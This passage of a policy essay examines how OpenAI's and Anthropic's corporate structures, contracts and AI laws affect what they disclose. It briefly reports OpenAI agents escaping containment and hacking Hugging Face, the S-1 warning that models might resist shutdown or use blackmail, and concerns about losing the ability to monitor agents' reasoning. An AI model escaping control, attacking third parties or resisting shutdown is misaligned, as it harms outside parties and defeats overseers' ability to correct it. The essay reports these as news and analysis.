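The threat to cancel equity could have kept people quiet even if, as OpenAI says, it never cancelled any. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". If it is unusual among companies that pay their staff in equity, the threat was a choice by OpenAI's management rather than an automatic result of becoming a for-profit.

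OpenAI withdrew the threat within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

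Former employees still could not disclose confidential information. Someone who thought OpenAI had rushed a safety test could now say so, but could not publish the test results to prove it. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered technical secrets, so the exit agreements mainly restricted what people could say about safety and how the company was run.

Later protections for whistleblowers have mostly concerned reports to the government. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers asked the US securities regulator to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, and California's frontier AI law now protects employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic risks to the government. These measures make it harder for a developer to hide a danger from the government, but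 they do much less to increase public disclosure, because a regulator may keep what it learns confidential.

A nonprofit without equity could have asked departing staff for the same non-disparagement promise in return for severance pay. Anthropic, which does have equity, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said it was removing them. But severance is extra money, often a few months' salary, and a person who turns it down keeps everything they have already earned, whereas OpenAI's employees stood to lose years of past pay. A nonprofit can defer some of an employee's pay and attach conditions to it, but American charities may pay only reasonable compensation, so few of their employees would have millions of dollars at risk.

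Equity can discourage criticism even if no contract forbids it. A former employee who still holds equity loses money when bad news lowers the company's value. If the company is unlisted, the employee may also need its cooperation to sell. A stock exchange listing reduces this dependence because former employees can eventually sell their shares to anyone. Former employees of a nonprofit hold no equity in it, so they have neither reason to stay quiet.

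### Limits on what researchers may publish

Any employer can review its researchers' work before publication, and OpenAI has faced complaints that it did so in its own interest. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. His farewell message described a conflict between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by Wired. Unnamed sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms like job losses and preferred to promote good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of his team had also left.

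OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist the year before. In a message to staff, Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for the effects of the technology it released. He may have meant that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as describe problems, but the same argument could justify holding back a paper because of how people might react to it.

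OpenAI has since published research on the subject it supposedly avoided. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) analysed 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, to identify which were at risk of automation and which might grow or be reorganised. OpenAI also started a programme to fund outside economists who study the effects of AI on workers and businesses, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. So it did not ban research on job losses. Cunningham's complaint is harder to test, because readers cannot tell from published studies which findings a company decided to leave out.

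Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, also cited limits on publishing when he left in October 2024. eWeek quotes him as saying it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. His full explanation, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is more sympathetic to OpenAI. He wrote that some limits were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but that the constraints had become too much for him. He attributed the difficulty to OpenAI's high profile, which meant that people reviewed its work from many angles. A nonprofit as prominent as OpenAI might have become just as cautious.

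Anthropic was for-profit from the start, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. A company that sells AI can therefore talk openly about job losses, perhaps partly because such warnings also make its products look capable.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information, and said their misconduct went beyond contact with an outside group.

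The dismissals came after OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

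Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, in a letter dated 8 October, the three researchers said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. They also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it. The researchers warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

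OpenAI rejected this account the next day. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said many of its researchers already worked with outside safety organisations. It also agreed with the fired researchers that it should remain possible to monitor frontier models.

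OpenAI did not publish what its investigation found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers about the additional breach of trust. He also writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but these outsiders had no more access to the evidence than anyone else. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators, especially if they do not know which conversations OpenAI considered improper.

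OpenAI had dismissed staff over alleged leaks before. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) names the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Neither episode required investors or equity, since most American employers, including nonprofits, can dismiss people for breaking confidentiality rules. Commercialisation matters mainly because it gives a developer more information that it wants to keep confidential. Protection for whistleblowers who contact the government might not help a researcher accused of telling METR too much, because METR is a private organisation.

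### The October 2026 dispute over outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October.

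The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. One proposal was for a company's employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have stopped an evaluator stationed at one developer from also working at another. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from including confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Such terms are normal when technology companies hire outside firms. They cause more trouble in a safety evaluation because the information that shows how dangerous a model is may also be commercially valuable.

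Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

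The two replies leave room for different kinds of control. A developer with a right of approval can stop a report, while one that can only redact must let the report appear but can still remove the evidence for its conclusions. How much this matters depends on what counts as confidential and whether the evaluator may object in public.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, without revealing what they cover. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access,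 of which METR has the highest.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic thus gave up its veto over METR but kept one at the first level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review. An evaluator hoping for better access may be reluctant to criticise the company that grants it.

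Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic also gave two separate reasons for secrecy, that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive and that malicious people might use some information. The METR team has signed binding agreements and may not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

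These details can matter for safety. In an earlier review, Anthropic told METR how much it had increased effective computing power from one model to the next, because its assessment of the new model relied partly on continuity with older ones. Some architectures also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator without this information may have to trust the company on an important part of its safety argument.

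METR had criticised Anthropic publicly before the October terms. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The new agreement therefore put in writing a freedom METR had already used, and gave it much more to report on.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels, although it noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Commercial concerns thus accounted for four of the five redactions, though this sample is too small to show a general pattern.

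After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redacted non-public information from a report by METR and Redwood. The evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

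OpenAI began as a nonprofit and Anthropic as a for-profit company, yet both reportedly sought the same control in the same month, so a change of legal form cannot explain both cases. Competition is a better explanation, and a nonprofit with equally valuable secrets would probably have asked for similar terms. Investors may have added pressure, since both companies were preparing for possible stock market listings.

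Evaluators may also disclose less because they depend on the developer to invite them. METR and Redwood acknowledged that when they drafted and redacted their report, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed that month included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work, so developers could still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms.

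## Reporting duties set by corporate form and by AI law

Contracts limit what investors, staff and evaluators may reveal about a developer, while the law determines what the developer itself must publish. Some legal reporting duties depend on corporate form, so a change of form can change what the public learns even if the managers' attitude to openness stays the same. The duties tied to corporate form concern finances and governance, and none requires a developer to publish a model's size, training data or training method.

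| Form in US law | Main public report | What outsiders still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit charity | Form 990, a tax return, every year | Donors' names; accounts of for-profit subsidiaries |
| Private company | A short notice when it raises money | Accounts, most owners, contracts |
| Unlisted Delaware PBC | The same notice; a report on its public benefit only if its own rules require one | Accounts, most owners, contracts |
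| Listed company, including a listed PBC | S-1, then annual and quarterly reports and notices of major events | Some contract terms; technical details |

### The nonprofit's tax return

Most American charities file a Form 990 with the IRS every year. It covers the charity's mission, income, spending and grants, and the pay of its directors and senior staff. Federal law requires charities to let anyone inspect the form, although most may remove donors' names from the public copy. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects OpenAI's filings from 2016 to 2024.

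OpenAI's early Form 990s revealed a good deal because the nonprofit employed the researchers and paid the bills. The form for 2016 showed that OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million, and the next year's showed that it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing. The cloud computing figure is about as close as a Form 990 comes to technical disclosure. A rival could use it to estimate how much computing power OpenAI was buying, but not to learn how OpenAI used that power.

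After OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary, the nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP. Expenses fell because OpenAI had moved most of its work into a company that did not have to publish a tax return. By 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* listed one employee and revenue of $691,271, while its businesses took in billions of dollars that year. The form lists 13 related entities, but the columns for their income and assets are blank.

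Some facts about the business still reach the public this way, because the IRS also asks what a charity's leaders earn from related organisations. In 2024 a related organisation paid Altman $65,638, not counting benefits. Three current or former leaders also took part in an equity scheme. The IRS instructs filers to list such people and the amounts involved, but OpenAI did not name the three. It wrote only that their stakes had a liquidation value of $0 when granted. Readers learn little from that figure, because such stakes give their holders a share of later growth.

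OpenAI's 2019 change in structure sharply reduced what the public could learn about its spending and pay, though nobody had to decide to be more secretive. This is the clearest direct effect of corporate form on disclosure at OpenAI. The reduction came from moving the work into a subsidiary, since a nonprofit that sold its models directly would have had to report the revenue.

Ebrahim also found that the word "safely" was missing from OpenAI's mission in the form for 2024 (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). OpenAI had previously described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The new version was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim concluded that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that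 the company had removed all safety language from its mission statement.

The change is weaker evidence than these accounts suggest. OpenAI had used the shorter wording in public since its 2018 Charter. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still described the nonprofit's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. OpenAI also agreed with California that the mission in its certificate of incorporation would stay the same. OpenAI thus changed the summary of its mission on a tax form but kept its legal purpose. The form also describes its safety committee and several safety projects. Dropping the word may still reflect a change in priorities, but the form alone is not enough to show that.

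The episode does show why a standard annual form is useful. OpenAI had to describe its mission in the same place every year, so outsiders could compare the versions. But the information came late. OpenAI signed the 2024 form on 17 November 2025, the last day the IRS allows with an extension. The OpenAI Foundation is still a charity and has to keep filing, although Fortune described the 2024 form as OpenAI's last filing as a tax-exempt organisation.

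The IRS also asks charities on Form 990 whether they let the public see their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. In its form for 2021, OpenAI answered that these were "available upon request". When Wired asked for them, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix indicated that the policy had changed in 2022 and that OpenAI now followed the industry's practice of not distributing internal documents, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024). On the 2024 form, OpenAI wrote that no documents were available "except as required by law".

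Charities have to answer the IRS's question, but federal law does not generally require them to hand over all these documents, so much of the earlier openness was voluntary. The date when OpenAI stopped offering the documents fits commercialisation and greater public attention better than the change of legal form. OpenAI was still offering them more than two years after it created the for-profit subsidiary. By its own account, it stopped in 2022, when it was already selling access to its models. It launched ChatGPT late that year.

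### What a PBC must report, and to whom

What a PBC must publish depends on the state where it is incorporated. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's PBCs, requires a statement to stockholders at least once every two years. The company must publish that statement only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it. Ebrahim writes that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public. That description fits many other states, whose laws follow a model statute requiring an annual public report.

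The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it can leave out openness. Delaware does not require an outside auditor or a third party's standard, though a company may use either.

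Few people can sue over a PBC's conduct. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion. A listing therefore lets many more investors bring such a lawsuit, and lawsuits often make internal documents public.

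OpenAI must publish an annual public report because of an agreement with a state official, not because it is a PBC. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to its restructuring, it agreed that the PBC would publish "fully public reports at least annually" to demonstrate progress toward its mission. This duty was new, so on this point the 2025 restructuring increased what OpenAI had to disclose. The commitment is a single sentence that does not specify topics or measures, or require anyone to check the reports. Because the reports are meant to demonstrate progress, they may well be close to advertising.

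Most of the other information the agreement requires goes only to the California Attorney General's office. OpenAI must give the office the contract that grants the nonprofit's safety committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. It must give notice before making material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a new mission for the PBC. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter. OpenAI also committed to give the Delaware Department of Justice advance notice of significant changes in governance, but the department's list of commitments includes no public report.

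State officials can use this information to supervise OpenAI, but they do not have to share it. In September 2026, shortly before the first annual report was due, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the report should cover. The group wanted OpenAI to explain which decisions it counts as safety and security matters, because the nonprofit's remaining power depends on that definition. It also asked when the safety committee had delayed a model and what the committee had known before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agreement does not require OpenAI to answer any of these questions.

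A lawsuit has already revealed more about the committee than any reporting duty has. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Court documents from the case also showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held equity in Cerebras.

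An unlisted public benefit corporation does not have to publish transactions in which its directors or executives have an interest. The nonprofit's tax return covers business between the nonprofit and its own leaders, but it can leave out contracts that a subsidiary signs. A listed American company must disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest.

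### Why private companies can stay silent

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to report on their business. Private companies, even very large ones, mostly escape these rules. In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) blame this on the JOBS Act of 2012 and the loosening of rules on private fundraising.

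Before the JOBS Act, a company with 500 shareholders generally had to start reporting publicly even if it never listed. The act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or financial expertise, and left most employees who receive shares as pay out of the count. Investors can also pool their money in a fund that counts as one shareholder. Under Regulation D, a private company may raise unlimited sums from wealthy people and institutions. It files a brief notice of the amount but no financial statements. Investors may demand detailed figures before they invest, but they receive them in confidence.

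OpenAI and Anthropic both raised tens of billions of dollars this way. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that OpenAI's capped-profit structure and Anthropic's PBC status worked in practice as "accountability shields". But neither form reduced what the company had to report to the public, because an ordinary private corporation would have had to report no more. Both developers could keep their accounts private because they were unlisted. In Britain, however, even private companies must file accounts on a public register, so Google DeepMind's main British company publishes annual figures although Alphabet owns all of it.

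### What a listing changes

A company that wants to list in the United States files an S-1, which includes audited accounts and describes the company's business, risks, ownership and management. It may first submit a confidential draft, but must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so the public learned nothing about its finances from that filing.

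A listed company publishes annual and quarterly reports and discloses major events within days. When Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in October 2025, President Trump was moving to end the quarterly requirement. They proposed requiring companies to report serious AI incidents promptly, as companies already must do for serious cyberattacks. Without such a rule, a listed developer has to judge whether an incident matters to investors, and a dangerous failure might not matter to them if it costs little money.

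Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risk descriptions take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it. It also wrote that flaws could pass from one model to the next if AI builds its successors, and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

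Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies usually disclose a long list of risks. They have a legal reason, since investors find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about. A warning that something could happen doesn't tell readers how likely it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's S-1 in detail, thought the company had played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He read the filing as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company.

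Outsiders learned more from the financial figures. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That includes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Zvi puts its computing commitments much higher, at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. It lost more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable.

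The S-1 also sets out five classes of shares. Two carry the powers of the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public buys Class A shares, which have votes and a claim on profits. Google and Amazon also receive Class N shares, which carry no vote until they sell them. Employees hold Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on special matters, and receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. As a private company, Anthropic had explained the trust in general terms, but investors now need to know exactly which shareholders can outvote the others.

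A company applying for a listing must file its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and important contracts, publish audited accounts, and describe how it handles deals with insiders. These disclosures cover much of what OpenAI, a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, declined to give Wired. A private company has to publish less than a charity, but a listed company generally has to publish more. A developer that moves from nonprofit to private company to listed company might therefore disclose less about its organisation at first, and later more than it did as a nonprofit.

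Companies can still redact contract terms without the regulator's prior permission if the terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential, so a cloud contract might appear without its prices. An early public version of an S-1 can also leave out figures that the company will add later. Zvi found many of the most interesting financial numbers blank in Anthropic's.

No securities rule requires a company to disclose a model's architecture, training method or data. A listed company must describe its business and the importance of its patents and trade secrets, but it doesn't have to reveal the secrets themselves. Anthropic's computing commitments show how much money it expects to spend but not how much computing power it used for any one model. They may help a rival judge Anthropic's ambitions but would hardly help the rival copy Claude.

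Securities law makes what a company publishes more believable. Investors can sue if an S-1 contains a false statement or one made misleading by an omission. A developer takes a smaller legal risk when it exaggerates in a blog post that no investor relies on. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claims, and the risk of a lawsuit partly addresses this problem, but only for matters that could affect the value of the developer's shares.

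A stock market listing reveals less about a developer that belongs to a much larger company. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, before its own listing, so its prospectus and later reports had to cover xAI's business along with rockets and satellite internet. American accounting rules require separate figures only for business segments above a certain size, and managers have some freedom in defining those segments. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years without publishing full accounts for their AI laboratories. Investors can therefore learn much more from American filings about Anthropic's finances than about Google DeepMind's.

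### The EU's training-data summaries

AI laws mostly apply regardless of corporate form. The European Union's AI Act covers any person, company, public authority or other body that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, developers releasing new models have had to publish a summary of the training data, using a European Commission template. For models released before that date, they have until August 2027. The duty also covers models released free under an open-source licence.

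The law does require some technical disclosure about training data, but the template requires much less than a full list of sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticizes it for accepting broad ranges instead of exact amounts. Developers do have to list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken.

Major developers initially ignored even the duty to publish a summary of their training data. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models in Europe, and Open Future found that each had published only a short passage about the training data. OpenAI's passage mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. All three had signed the EU's Code of Practice, in which they acknowledged the duty.

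In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues still found no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the five summaries they assessed from other developers, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM passed, and the public Swiss AI project's summary for Apertus did best, with top marks throughout. Corporate form does not explain these results well, because Hugging Face and xAI were both for-profit companies. Hugging Face builds its reputation by sharing models, while xAI competes to build the most capable ones.

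Developers could at first delay without being fined, because the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Open Future suggests that each company was waiting for another to publish first. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The early record shows that a duty to disclose achieves little without a penalty, but it does not show how developers behave once they can be fined.

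Open Future also doubts that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, since the leading developers probably train on much the same public data. If so, developers have little competitive reason to withhold the summaries, and fear of copyright lawsuits would better explain why they do. But developers also buy data and generate their own, and details of that data could be valuable to rivals.

The AI Act requires developers to keep more extensive records for officials. Their technical documentation must cover a model's architecture, size, training process and computing power. The EU's AI Office can demand these records but must protect trade secrets, so the documentation does not become public. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

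### California and New York

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whether or not users pay, and covers systems released since 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website. The summary must, among other things, name the sources or owners of the data and state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. The law makes no explicit exception for trade secrets, and xAI sued to block it shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal them. The law sets no penalty of its own, and the term "high-level" leaves developers a lot of room to be vague.

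California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly concerns safety disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. This report can be a system card.

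Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot escape the stricter duties by moving its business into another company. When OpenAI made such a move in 2019, by contrast, its Form 990 became much less useful.

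Developers must report serious incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but the reports are confidential. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. Its first report may therefore show that developers had several serious incidents without naming the companies involved.

Making a published promise enforceable can also lead a developer to promise less. OpenAI already had a voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy also covers models OpenAI uses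 internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. Readers now know which promises are legally binding, but OpenAI has a reason to keep those promises narrow because it faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks them.

*OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. These requirements would go beyond disclosure. They would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so a developer that fears losing ground by acting alone would have less to fear from them.

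New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state. The bill the legislature first passed exempted universities engaged in academic research, one of the few provisions in these AI laws that depend directly on the type of organisation.

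Size matters much more than corporate form. California's strictest duties apply to a nonprofit with enough revenue and computing power, but not to a small company that trains modest models. Only a developer that sells a great deal, or belongs to a group that does, is likely to pass the $500 million revenue threshold. Commercial success can therefore require a developer to disclose more about safety, even if it withholds details of how it builds its models.

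## Safety as a reason to withhold and as a subject of disclosure

The security exception in California's frontier AI law allows developers to withhold information that some people would use to do harm, a reason for secrecy that doesn't depend on profit. Outsiders find this reason hard to check because withholding the same information usually also protects the developer's business. Safety concerns have also led developers to publish things they once did not, such as test results and reports of their models' misbehaviour.

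### The argument for withholding

A developer that withholds information can still publish it later, but once people have copied a model's weights or learned a method of attack, the developer cannot undo the release, even if it later finds the danger greater than it thought. Waiting is therefore often the cautious choice when the possible harm is large and nobody knows how likely it is. It also gives defenders time, which they need because they may have to repair thousands of systems, while an attacker needs only one weakness that works. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

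Publication can also speed up a dangerous race. A better training method helps every developer that reads about it, including careless ones. The leading developer then has less time to test its models before a rival catches up, and someone may build an uncontrollable system sooner, even if nobody intends to misuse the method.

Both arguments also apply to nonprofits, because publishing a dangerous method does the same damage whoever publishes it. A 2016 email by Ilya Sutskever and the initial refusal to release the full GPT-2 model show that OpenAI accepted this reasoning before it had any investors.

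On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement on OpenAI's website, the companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did tell defenders that the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and that both companies will move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

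Safety is a good explanation for most of this secrecy, because an attacker who learned the methods might be able to use them before the owners of vulnerable systems had replaced their cryptography. Competition is a poor explanation, since a way to attack a cipher does little to help a rival build a better model, and the two leading rivals had each found weaknesses anyway. The companies also gave up some of the prestige of publishing a mathematical breakthrough, although their announcement still advertised what their unreleased models could do. Their reason for withholding the discovery timelines is less clear. The timelines might show how easily an adversary could repeat the work, but they would also show how long the companies had known about the weaknesses.

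Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic published when the danger was low and withheld when it was high, as the safety explanation predicts. Its stock market listing in between could also explain the change, but OpenAI made the same choice in December without having listed.

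Secrecy makes results harder to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that when an attack runs in a few hours, as the one on HAWK does, its discoverers can share the code so that anyone can confirm it works. Subtler attacks may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right claim. The public has neither code nor proof for the December findings, and has to rely on the two companies and the US government, which had referred to the discoveries three days earlier.

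The value of secrecy also depends on how soon someone else will make the same discovery. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy only gives the owners of vulnerable systems time to replace their cryptography, and it helps only if they do so.

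### A test for separating safety from commercial motives

Some facts about how a model is made would hardly help an attacker, such as the electricity used to train it, the pay and working conditions of the data workers who label examples and rate its answers, and the terms on which publishers license their text. If a developer withholds these too, outsiders can conclude that safety is not its only reason for secrecy.

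| Information | Use to an attacker | Other reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| How to break cryptography in use | High | Few |
| Weights of a model with dangerous abilities | High, because users can remove the safeguards | Customers could run the model without paying the developer |
| Training method | Low for most criminals, higher for a state with enough chips | Rivals could copy it |
| Energy used in training | Very low | Rivals could estimate computing power; environmental criticism |
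| Pay and conditions of data workers | Very low | Criticism and labour disputes |
| Data licences | Very low | Weaker bargaining position; copyright lawsuits |

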